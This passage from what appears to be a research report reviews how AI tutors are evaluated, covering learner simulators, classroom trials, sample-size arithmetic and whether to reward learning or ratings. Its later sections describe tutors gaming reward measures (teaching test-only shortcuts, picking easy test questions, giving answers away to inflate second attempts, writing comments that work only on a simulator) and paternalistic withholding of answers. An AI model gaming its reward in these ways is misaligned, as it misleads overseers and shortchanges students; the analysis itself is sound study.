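### Predicting how programmers use comments

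Records of what students did after reading a comment are a better guide than anyone's idea of what they should do. In *ParaStudent*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) used such records from the Berkeley programming course described earlier, where an AI tutor comments on code that fails a test. They trained small models on the submissions of 445 students in one semester, then predicted the next submissions of 479 students in another.

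The trained models wrote bad code that was believable as student work. GPT-5, told to act like a student, wrote code that mostly worked from the first attempt, while real students improved slowly and then passed everything at the end.

The researchers also checked whether the simulations showed which students would apply the tutor's comments correctly. They split real series of attempts at the median, based on how successfully the student used the comments. Given one series from each half, the best trained model scored the more successful one higher about 80% of the time. The models that relied on instructions did so between 51% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

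That is a real advance, but it doesn't show that the simulator can tell a good comment from a bad one. Different series come from different students and problems, and a model that has seen a student's earlier attempts may only be recognising who is struggling. One comparison supports this reading. Niousha and colleagues trained the simulator with and without the tutor's comments. With the comments, the average error in predicting the share of tests a submission would pass fell from 28.2 to 27.9 percentage points on familiar problems, and from 29.6 to 27.0 on new ones. The comments may have done little to change what students wrote, or the simulator may have been able to infer most of their content from the code they were based on.

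### A simulator for each student

*StudentSim*, the source of the chess experiment described earlier, builds a separate simulator for each learner. The obstacle is that one person leaves few records. A typical learner in its collection of English essays wrote three. Training therefore has two stages:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, trains on the pooled records of many learners and picks up common mistakes. For chess, these were 100,000 records from 100 players.
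2. A copy of that model continues training on one learner's records, such as 1,000 from a single player.

A fifth of the records include advice and a corrected answer, and the rest contain only what the learner did. The simulator predicted an average of 51% of a player's moves when the first stage used pooled records, compared with 46% when the researchers replaced them with that player's own records repeated 100 times.

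*StudentSim* reports two scores, fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity measures how well the simulator matches what the learner did alone, which is the exact move in chess, the rate and kinds of error in an essay, or the answer chosen from four options in a maths problem. Responsiveness is the share of mistakes that the simulator corrects after advice.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
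|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30 players) | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing (15 learners) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths (15 students) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The large gap in chess fidelity between StudentSim and GPT-5.4 is partly due to a difference in their input. StudentSim was given five likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts how people of a given rating play, and GPT-5.4 was not. Maia2 alone is therefore the fairer comparison, and StudentSim still beat its score of 0.45. In the other two subjects, where StudentSim and GPT-5.4 had identical input, the gaps in fidelity were 0.05 and 0.03.

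StudentSim matched 63.8% of students' answers to the maths test problems. A program that got every problem right would have matched 70.6%, because students answered that share correctly. StudentSim may still be better than such a program at predicting wrong answers, which are the ones a tutor needs, but the overall score can't show this.

### What the responsiveness score rewards

A simulator scores well on responsiveness if it reaches the right answer, whatever a real learner would have done. In chess, the right answer is the best move according to Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Language models wrote the advice after the recorded games were played, so nobody knows how the players would have responded to it. In the English data, real teachers wrote the corrections, but the right answer is still the teacher's version, not the learner's next attempt.

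A score of 0.91 means that the simulated players found the engine's move after 91% of the comments. They found it 99.6% of the time when the advice explained the mistake and gave the correction, and 76% of the time when it only asked questions. Real players would probably do worse, especially with questions alone. Beyond some point, a higher score means that the simulated student is less realistic, and a student who always takes advice is the kind that Do and colleagues warn about.

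The score also rose suspiciously fast, from 0.17 with no examples of advice in training to 0.83 when 2.5% of the training records included advice. In all of those records the correct reply was the engine's move, so the model could have learned partly to look for a stronger move whenever it saw advice, regardless of the content. The content must matter to some extent, because explanations worked better than questions. Giving the simulated players advice meant for a different mistake would show how much it matters.

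*StudentSim* defends the choice of target on the grounds that some educational tests deliberately measure how far a learner gets with help, and that training a tutor requires knowing whether its advice had the intended effect. The researchers accept that whether simulated students behave as real ones do after advice is a separate question, which would need controlled studies with real students.

### The chess tutor experiment

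The chess experiment rewarded tutors for how much a simulated student's move improved after their advice. It compared three versions of a tutor already trained on examples of chess advice. One received no further training, another trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and the third trained with StudentSim.

The version trained with StudentSim had a more complicated reward:

reward = improvement in the move × style factor × accuracy factor

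The style factor favours comments that teach by asking questions, and the accuracy factor penalises comments that misdescribe the board. Both can outweigh the simulated student's result. Suppose a comment leads to a move that is three pawns better, which gives a reward of 0.54 before the other factors are applied. If a classifier is 90% sure that the comment uses the questioning style, the style factor is 0.82 and the reward falls to 0.44. If the classifier is only 10% sure, the factor is 0.17 and the reward falls to 0.09. Even a comment in the wrong style that turned a lost game into a won one would get only about 0.16.

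Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' comments on 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written each comment. They produced 74 sets of ratings, each covering all three tutors.

| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
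| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

StudentSim's tutor came first on every measure, but its largest gains were on the two that its extra factors targeted. The accuracy factor penalised factual errors about the board, and the tutor made fewer of them. The style factor rewarded questions, and the players rated personalisation for a student who prefers to learn through questions. The tutor's rating for guidance, the measure closest to teaching quality, was about a third of a point higher than without reinforcement learning and a quarter of a point higher than GPT-5.4's.

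*StudentSim* attributes all of these gains to the simulator because the extra factors come from the simulator's internal activity, which researchers can't access in a closed model such as GPT-5.4. But the factors score only the tutor's comment. The researchers could have separated the factors' effect from the simulated student's by applying them to the same comments while GPT-5.4 chose the moves, or by training a tutor with StudentSim's moves alone.

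The experiment doesn't test whether imitating individual students helps, because the reward used the pooled simulator from the first stage. The evidence that GPT-5.4 harmed accuracy is also weak, since the difference between 75.7% and 71.6% is three comments out of 74.

Finally, the raters were strong players judging advice on behalf of someone else. The researchers leave it to a later study of real use to test whether learners improve.

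### Predicting a trial before it happens

A sufficient test of a simulator would be to predict, before a trial begins, which of two kinds of feedback will teach real learners more. It would work like this:

1. Researchers choose two kinds of comment on the same mistakes.
2. The simulator receives both, and the researchers record which one it favours and by how much.
3. Real students receive one or the other at random.
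4. A week later, the students take a test on new problems without help.
5. The researchers compare the results with the prediction, and repeat the process with other pairs of comments.

The trials are feasible. *E-TRIALS* (2025) describes experiments on ASSISTments, an online maths platform, that randomly assign students to different kinds of help. One compares examples that closely resemble the student's problem with ones that differ from it. In another, some students reflect on what confuses them before they request another hint. A simulator could predict the result of each experiment before students take part.

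One correct prediction would prove little, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Over 20 trials, a simulator would need at least 15 correct predictions to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. A simulator whose true accuracy is 70% would get that many only about 42% of the time. Over 50 trials, it would need at least 32 and would succeed about 86% of the time.

When two comments differ only slightly in how much they teach, a trial can rank them wrongly, and even a perfect simulator will then disagree with the result. In a trial with 1,600 students in each group, a comment that is better by 0.1 standard deviations will almost always come out ahead, but one that is better by only 0.02 will come out behind nearly 30% of the time. The researchers should therefore compare the predicted sizes of the effects with the measured ones, and include some pairs of comments that differ greatly.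 They should also test whether the simulator predicts better than experienced teachers, or than a simple rule such as always choosing the comment with more information. If the rule predicts just as well, the developer could use it instead of the simulator.

These tests need to compare what simulated and real students learn. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tests whether models can predict how learners rate feedback, and notes that earlier work with simulated learners generally skipped this check. Accurate predictions of ratings would be useful for some purposes, but a tutor trained on them would still be rewarded for approval, only from simulated learners instead of real ones.

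Teachers' ordinary comments are the easiest to collect, but testing only those could miss errors that matter in training, when the tutor will move towards whatever the simulator overrates. Some trials should therefore pair a teacher's comment with one from a tutor already trained against the simulator. If simulated students learn much more from the tutor's comment but real students learn no more from it, the tutor has learned to write comments that work only on the simulator.

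## Trials with real learners

Researchers have to test people to find out whether feedback taught them anything, and few have done so. Adak and colleagues coded 88 tutoring studies and sorted them by the strongest evidence each one gave about learners. The last column applies each level of evidence to the shirt question.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
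| A part of the tutor, or a single reply, works as intended | 12 | The tutor recognises that £28 is wrong |
| Teaching quality | 49 | Experts rate the pointer as good teaching |
| What happens next in the task | 17 | The student's second attempt is right |
| Measured learning in people | 9 | The student does better in a test without help |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | The student solves the coat question a week later |

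Seventy-six studies reached at least the level of teaching quality, and 34 reported some result for a learner or a task. Only 10 of those 34 measured learning in people, and one met the strict criterion for transfer or delayed retention. Many of the studies that didn't measure learning never set out to. From the 10 that measured it, Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that their success depends on how the tutor works, whether students engage with it, what the researchers compare it with and when they test.

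### LearnLM with a tutor checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, the Google model trained to follow teachers' instructions. The trial ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 using Eedi, an online maths platform. Whenever a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It randomly assigned some students to written hints and the others to tutoring by chat, and it randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM for each chat.

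A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted for students, then sent, edited or replaced it. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later check of the drafts they had changed found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
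| Right at least once in the questions after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring learning, since students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that question was 5.5 percentage points, or roughly 0.11 standard deviations. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability under the team's model, ran from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The team puts the chance that supervised LearnLM was better than human tutors at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves about one chance in 16 that it was no better. LearnLM's lead over written hints was 10 points and much more certain.

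The rows also show that the choice of measure matters. Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points on the second attempt but by only 4.5 on the next topic. A developer who rewarded second attempts would have overestimated the tutors' advantage on the next topic nearly sixfold. They would also have seen little difference between LearnLM and the human tutors, because more than 90% of students in both groups got the second attempt right.

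The trial can't show how LearnLM would have done alone, because supervisors could change its drafts. The most common reason for these changes (44.3%) was to adjust the pace so that students didn't get frustrated. One tutor described children who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them why it was right. Without a supervisor, some of them might have stopped replying. The trial also had no delayed test, and the organisations that made LearnLM and run the platform conducted it.

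Other comparisons of AI and human tutors are less favourable to AI. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a study in which AI maths tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

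A larger trial on the Eedi platform should be more informative. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) sets out a plan for about 1,200 students in ten UK schools, with four groups:

- 225 students get Eedi's usual written help.
- 375 get a supervised AI tutor that knows the question, the student's answer and the misconception behind it.
- 375 get the same tutor with the student's past results and earlier misconceptions as well.
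- 225 get a human tutor.

The main outcome is students' scores on a standardised maths test taken before and after a term of tutoring. These scores are much harder to influence than answers to the next question on the same platform. The two AI groups differ only in what the tutor knows about the student, so comparing them comes close to comparing two kinds of feedback. Tutoring was due to end on 21 June 2026, but Eedi Labs does not appear to have published results.

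### Choosing the next problem instead of the next comment

A trial in Taipei did use reinforcement learning to raise scores in an unaided exam. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught the programming language Python to students at ten high schools over five months. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, whose instructions told it not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem:

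1. It estimates what the student knows at the start, how fast they learn and how far they could get, using a survey and any earlier results.
2. The student solves a problem, with the chatbot's help if they want it.
3. A language model estimates how many serious attempts the student needed and how productively they used the chatbot, and the algorithm updates its estimates.
4. The algorithm simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that should raise the student's mastery most, and sets the first problem in it.

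The second group scored 0.150 standard deviations higher on the final exam, which students took on paper without devices. The standard error was 0.067, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008).

The algorithm changed the order of the problems, not the wording of the chatbot's feedback, so the result is not evidence that rewarding a model for what people learn would improve its comments. Problem order is also easier to optimise. The algorithm chose among four levels of difficulty, so it had few ways to exploit a mistake in its simulation. A model that writes comments has many more, because it can vary the wording freely.

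A developer working on feedback could copy the procedure Chung and colleagues used. They optimised an estimate of mastery, which the platform could calculate after every problem, and then checked the result with an exam that played no part in the optimisation. If the estimate had been wrong, there is a good chance the exam would have shown it.

The gain may have come from students working harder. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students in the second group spent more time and made more attempts, and these differences could statistically account for the whole gain. Chung and colleagues warn that they did not assign effort at random, so this explanation is less secure than the result. A judge model also rated the second group's conversations with the chatbot as better, and these students asked for explanations more often and answers less often. The chatbot had the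 same instructions for everyone, so the value of its replies may depend partly on whether the student has a suitable problem to ask about.

### Tutors that students hardly use

Most AI tutors respond only when a student writes to them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in the randomly chosen group practised on Khan Academy during their existing daily remedial maths sessions, with Khanmigo set to coach them and not give answers.

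Their maths achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise it by 0.14 standard deviations. Both figures include the benefit of practising on Khan Academy, and they are similar to the gains from Khan Academy without any AI.

Almost every student (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Because students seldom discussed their mistakes with Khanmigo, the quality of its comments would have made little difference to the trial's results.

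*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a much larger, negative effect from a University of Maryland trial in which students used the AI even less. The trial involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an assistant based on GPT-4o to their courses. Where the two groups taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

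*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Only two instructors still had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term, and in the default mode it simply gave answers. Bartanen argues that the large reported effects are hard to believe when so few people used the tool.

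A short calculation supports this. If an offer of help affects only the people who take it up, then

$$\text{effect of the offer} = \text{share who use it} \times \text{effect on those users}$$

If the offer lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations solely through the 15% of students who used the assistant, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, perhaps by changing how instructors ran their courses, or much of the difference is chance. Chance is plausible because there were only 30 instructors. If differences between instructors' groups of students account for 10% of the variation in grades, the 2,379 students provide about as much information as 270 students whose grades are unrelated, before accounting for the matching of similar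 courses.

In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university is holding back a wider release. The trial provides almost no evidence about feedback, whatever the explanation for the grades, because students asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7% of their requests. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions.

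*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), an article in the Hechinger Report, contrasts the Maryland trial with another study that Liu worked on. That study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona whose teachers could set them problems on Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that talks and draws. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. But the study did not randomise how much students practised, and keener students may have both practised more and scored higher. There is better evidence that half the students practised that much, a high share for educational software. Barshay suggests that having teachers choose the problems helped.

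Reports often convert such effects into months of schooling, but they use different rates. The organisation that commissioned the Goblins study equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three extra months. Chung and colleagues equated 0.15 with six to nine months, and at that rate the Goblins effect would equal four to seven months.

### Testing the comment or the offer

Average results in a trial can be equally disappointing whether a tutor teaches badly or nobody uses it. If the comments are bad, the developer should change what the reward favours. If students never read them, rewording them won't help, and the developer would do better to change when they appear or ask teachers to build them into lessons.

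The usual shortcut is to compare students who used the tutor with students who didn't, but that brings back the problem with Goblins. A better method is for the platform to wait until a student asks for a comment on the shirt question, then choose at random which of two comments to show. Every student in the comparison has asked for help and is about to read a comment, so a difference between the two groups' later scores must come from the comments.

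This design omits students who never ask and students who leave. Suppose one comment teaches slightly more but annoys people so much that a fifth of them never ask again. A test on the coat question would favour that comment, although students might learn less from the tutor over a year. The tutors who overrode LearnLM's questions when students got frustrated faced a similar risk. A developer would have to test everyone who saw either comment, including those who gave up, and keep following them after the first test.

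### Trials that compare one kind of help with another

Training needs comparisons between two kinds of feedback, and a few trials now provide them. Many of these trials appear in reviews from Stanford University. In March, the first review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), found 20 strong causal studies among more than 800 papers on AI in education. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 more. Of the 52 studies, 42 examined tools for students.

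The trial most relevant to the shirt question, by Cao and colleagues, involved 199 US college students. One group got the correct answer and an explanation from GPT-5 as soon as they had tried a task. The other group got encouragement first, then prompts and hints, and the answer only later. The first group did better in the test afterwards. The second group felt more encouraged and independent, put in more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often.

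Feedback that gave the full solution worked better than a pointer in Cao's trial, but in the Turkish school experiment the tutor that withheld answers did better. That tutor also had guidance written by teachers, and Walker and colleagues suggest that what such guidance says and how relevant it is to the lesson may also matter. Another difference is that the students in Cao's trial had attempted the task before they saw the answer, while many of the Turkish students had not. A rubric that always penalises giving the answer would have scored the worse feedback higher in Cao's trial, and ratings of how encouraging the feedback felt might have done the same.

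In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students used a textbook to prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students who could use the tutor from the start did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own.

In other trials, feedback improved students' current work but not what they could do later. In one by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants at a US university who received AI suggestions for their comments wrote nearly twice as much feedback, and it was of higher quality. Their students' revisions scored higher, so an AI rewarded for better revisions would have been rewarded here, even though the students did not do significantly better in a later test.

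Walker and colleagues also describe a later trial by Meyer and colleagues in German secondary schools. AI and teacher feedback led to similar revisions and similar writing afterwards, although students found the AI feedback more useful and motivating. Across the studies in the review, learners often had a better experience with AI without learning more.

Very few trials test students long after they stop using the AI. Contractor and Reyes found that 211 US undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more than others immediately afterwards and a week later. In a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, adding an AI tutor to a maths website improved results on the practised material only when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The students did not do significantly better overall in a delayed test. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet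 shown whether gains from AI last for longer periods.

### The cost of measuring learning

Trials like these could in principle supply the reward. The number of learners a trial needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it is looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two equal groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

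learners in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of learners.

The last two columns of the table show how much a good pre-test reduces the number of learners needed, and how much assigning whole classes instead of individuals increases it. These figures are based on the assumptions that the pre-test explains half the variation in final scores, that classes have 25 students, and that 10% of the variation lies between classes.

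| Difference (*d*) | Learners per group | With a pre-test | With whole classes assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 50 | 330 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 350 | 2,400 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 790 | 5,300 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,100 | 21,000 |

Most of the trials above are small by this standard. Chung and colleagues had about 385 students per group. Without other information, a trial of that size has only about a 55% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15. When trials are this small, the ones that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because overestimates are more likely to pass the threshold. The true benefit of choosing problems adaptively may well be below 0.15.

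Differences in effect between two comments are probably nearer the bottom of the table. The gains of 0.15 and 0.06 to 0.08 came from months of practice, and one comment on one mistake can hardly change a student's overall maths ability as much. It could still have a sizeable effect on questions that involve the same mistake, so *d* depends heavily on the test. The difference between the pointer and the full solution would barely affect scores on a standardised exam with one question on percentages, but it might show clearly on a test of five questions like the coat question.

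Scarlatos and colleagues trained their small tutor on 9,662 pairs of messages. Labeling those pairs by measured learning, with a separate trial for each pair, would take about 13.5 million student tests if the typical difference in learning were 0.15, and about 121 million if it were 0.05. At ten minutes per test, a single pair with a difference of 0.05 would take about 2,100 hours of students' time.

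Training doesn't need every label to be that reliable, because errors partly cancel out over many pairs. A developer could show each comment to far fewer students and train a reward model on the results. But those results would still have to contain enough information to show which kinds of comments help students learn, and a reward model trained on very noisy labels may learn chance features of the comments instead.

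Organisations that test learning carefully therefore test only a few questions at a time. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds education research in England, plans three trials of AI tools for 2027. The trials will compare guided AI with ordinary AI or no AI in maths and science, and two of them include tests one to three weeks after the lesson. The EEF is looking for up to 51, 63 and 20 schools for the three trials.

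### Ways to need fewer students

The simplest way to reduce the number of learners a trial needs is to give them a pre-test. Students differ far more in what they already know than in what one comment teaches them, so subtracting the part of their final scores that the pre-test predicts makes the effect of the feedback easier to see. If the pre-test explains a share *R*² of the variation in final scores, the trial needs only 1 − *R*² times as many learners. Eedi Labs expects its pre-test to explain half of the variation. Background surveys and differences between schools are a poor substitute for a pre-test, since they explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores on the Taipei exam.

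Even with the pre-test and 375 students in each AI group, Eedi Labs calculates only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. (The formula above gives about 49%.) If the trial finds no difference between the two AI tutors, the benefit of knowing a student's history could still be that large.

The last column of the table need not apply to an online platform, because software can show different comments to students in the same class. Chung and colleagues randomised individual students, whereas the Maryland researchers had to randomise instructors. Randomising students at the moment they ask for help reduces the number needed even further. If only 15% of the students in a trial read the comments, the average effect is 15% of the effect on those who read them, and the trial needs about 44 times as many students as one in which everyone does.

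A developer can test several features of feedback on the same students. For each comment, the platform could decide at random whether to include the answer, whether to name the wrong step and whether to open with praise. All the students contribute to all three comparisons, so about 12,600 students could reveal a difference of 0.05 for each feature, while three separate trials would need 37,800 in total. This works less well if one feature changes the effect of another. Butler's experiment, in which adding a mark cancelled the benefit of a comment, suggests that this sometimes happens. Detecting such interactions takes even more students.

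Adaptive experiments save students by dropping the weaker options early. Suppose a platform has 16 comments on the same mistake and 6,400 students. An ordinary trial shows each comment to 400 students. An adaptive one could use 1,600 students in each of four rounds:

| Round | Comments still in the trial | Students per comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 |
| 4 | 2 | 800 |

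After each round, the platform drops the lowest-scoring half of the comments. By the end, the last two comments have each reached 1,500 students, nearly four times as many as in the ordinary trial, so the platform can compare them about twice as precisely. This method also gives the worst comments to fewer students.

A good comment can drop out through bad luck. After the first round, a comment that is better than a rival by 0.1 standard deviations will still have the lower average about 24% of the time. Each round also has to wait for its test results, so with a test a week after each comment, the four rounds take at least a month. By then, a model in training could be writing quite different comments. Any adaptive scheme needs many learners to separate two comments that are almost equally good, but choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

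Finally, a platform could record every student's second attempt and give the delayed test to a random sample. The second attempts would help predict how the untested students would have scored. If they explain a quarter of the variation in delayed scores, the platform can skip at most a quarter of the delayed tests. It would have to keep checking that figure during training, because a tutor that learns to give answers away will raise scores on second attempts and make them a worse guide to learning.

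## Arguments about what is lost and what can go wrong

A developer who could easily measure learning might still have good reasons not to reward it. Ratings record some things that test scores miss, and a model might raise people's scores in ways they would object to. Rewarding ratings has some of the same faults, so these objections favor ratings only if rewarding learning would be worse.

### What a rating can tell a developer

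A test score shows whether a student can answer a question, but not why. Suppose a student reads the pointer about the shirt and a week later still answers £33 to the question about the coat. Perhaps the pointer was confusing, or dealt with something the student already knew, or sounded so impatient that the student closed the window. A rating with a sentence of explanation could show which, and the student gives it while still remembering what went wrong.

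Ratings can also fail to show whether a comment encouraged someone to keep working. *The Motivation Ceiling*, by the education researcher caitlinmaking, describes an experiment in which about 150 people followed a coding tutorial and got comments on their work at four points. The same language model wrote all the comments, but some people were told that a human teaching assistant had written theirs. Those who believed it spent about 28% longer on the task and wrote longer, more complex code, yet they rated the comments no more accurate or useful than the other participants did.

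The 28% figure excludes nearly half of the human-assistant group, who doubted what they had been told. The doubters spent less time focused on the task than people who knew their comments came from AI, so the average effect of the claim was smaller. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether a comment is encouraging should probably watch what people do next as well as ask them.

The question developers ask users also matters. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) had instructors try two chatbots meant to improve their teaching, one that asked questions and one that gave long explanations. The two got similar average ratings, but instructors' choice of which chatbot they preferred matched their choice of which taught them more in only 39% of cases. The study didn't test what the instructors had learned, but asking people which chatbot they liked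 clearly collects different information from asking which taught them more.

Some of what ratings record would eventually show up in learning scores anyway. *When not to help* (Steyvers, 2025) models an assistant whose users stop paying attention if it helps too often. The assistant estimates how well the person would do alone and weighs the benefit of helping against the risk of losing their attention. A tutor rewarded for a year's learning would have a similar reason not to annoy people.

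But respect matters for more than keeping students working. A humiliating comment would still be bad if it raised scores by two points, and judging it by scores alone would hide that.

### People who want an answer, not a lesson

If a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to their landlord, making them draft it themselves for their own good would be paternalistic. Scoring rules can easily build in this paternalism. The rubric for encouraging learning in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, deducts 7 points for giving a final answer and 4 for not asking guiding questions. If a developer applied this rubric to everyday requests, the most useful reply to someone checking a till receipt would lose at least 11 points.

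Students object to unwanted lessons too. One told a chatbot that caitlinmaking designed, "Stop asking me questions and just tell me what to do next." *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) argues that students tend to bypass guiding questions when they want a direct answer. Whether they engage depends partly on their aims, what they already know, how much effort they have made and what is at stake.

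The case for sometimes resisting a student's request starts from the student's own goals, which differ from one moment to the next. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations and found that students' messages became 36% to 96% shorter during assessments, as they moved from exploring a subject to extracting answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values, and notes that these can conflict within one person. For example, a student who chose in September to study maths may tonight just want the answer to a maths problem, and a thumbs-up tonight may reflect only the later preference.

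Quick answers can also affect what people can do later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but without it they then did worse and were more likely to give up. People who ask for an answer may not know about this effect. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) raises a similar concern about direct corrections, though it tested simulated students. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI, suggests training on people's long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction.

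Rewarding AI feedback for what people learn from it doesn't give a company the authority to decide what their real goals are. A student may have decided, after careful thought, to do the minimum in maths and spend the time on the violin. A company that claims to serve people's deeper goals can also dismiss any complaint as a passing want.

Companies may not want to withhold answers, because users can switch to a chatbot that supplies them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) acknowledges this commercial problem, but argues that the harms of pleasing people could eventually create pressure for change, and that new designs often alter norms and regulation. That may happen, but it gives a company little reason to be the first to withhold answers.

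### Study modes

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by letting people choose. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (July 2025) announced a ChatGPT setting that users can switch on or off during a conversation. When it is on, the chatbot uses questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving answers outright. Google has a similar tool, Guided Learning. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google was adding it to Search and to Google Classroom, its service for schools. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the Classroom version is for schools everywhere, while the Search version began as a pilot in some US schools.

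Study modes let a developer reward learning only in conversations where someone has asked to learn, so a student with study mode on gets a pointer, while a tenant who wants a letter written still gets the letter.

Students can switch the mode off just when homework is due. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. The assistant can't follow both requests. A tutor could offer a compromise, such as a ten-minute wait before a student can cancel a rule they set earlier, so that the student can still change their mind but not on impulse.

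In a classroom, the school, rather than the student, may decide whether to use the mode. Schools already decide what children study, so this is a familiar kind of paternalism. But a developer can't then treat a student's use of the mode as a sign that the student wants to be taught this way.

A study mode can also teach badly. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that in informal tests, the study modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spent almost no time finding out what a student already knew or wanted to achieve. Those tests are over a year old, and the modes may have improved. OpenAI built its first version from written instructions and said it would train the behaviour into its main models after learning from trials and students' opinions what worked. It also planned longer-term studies of learning. If students' opinions end up deciding the training, study mode will be optimised for approval too.

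### Ways to game a learning measure

A tutor rewarded for scores on the coat question could teach students that every percentage applies to the latest amount. They would correctly answer £36, but the rule fails for simple interest, where each year's interest is a percentage of the original sum. At 10% simple interest, £100 earns £20 over two years. A student who applied the rule would say £21, and the tutor's reward would never reflect the mistake.

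Developers can reduce teaching to the test by drawing questions from a large pool, hiding them from the tutor, and including some where shortcuts fail. It is harmful only to the extent that the test omits things students should learn. A student who can answer many different questions about percentages without help, weeks after the tutoring, has learned something about percentages. Ratings are harder to fix this way because people answer even a carefully worded rating question with an opinion.

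A tutor that chose its own test could also pick questions such as "What is 10% of £50?", which most students could answer without any teaching. Someone else should therefore set the test, and students who read different comments should take the same one.

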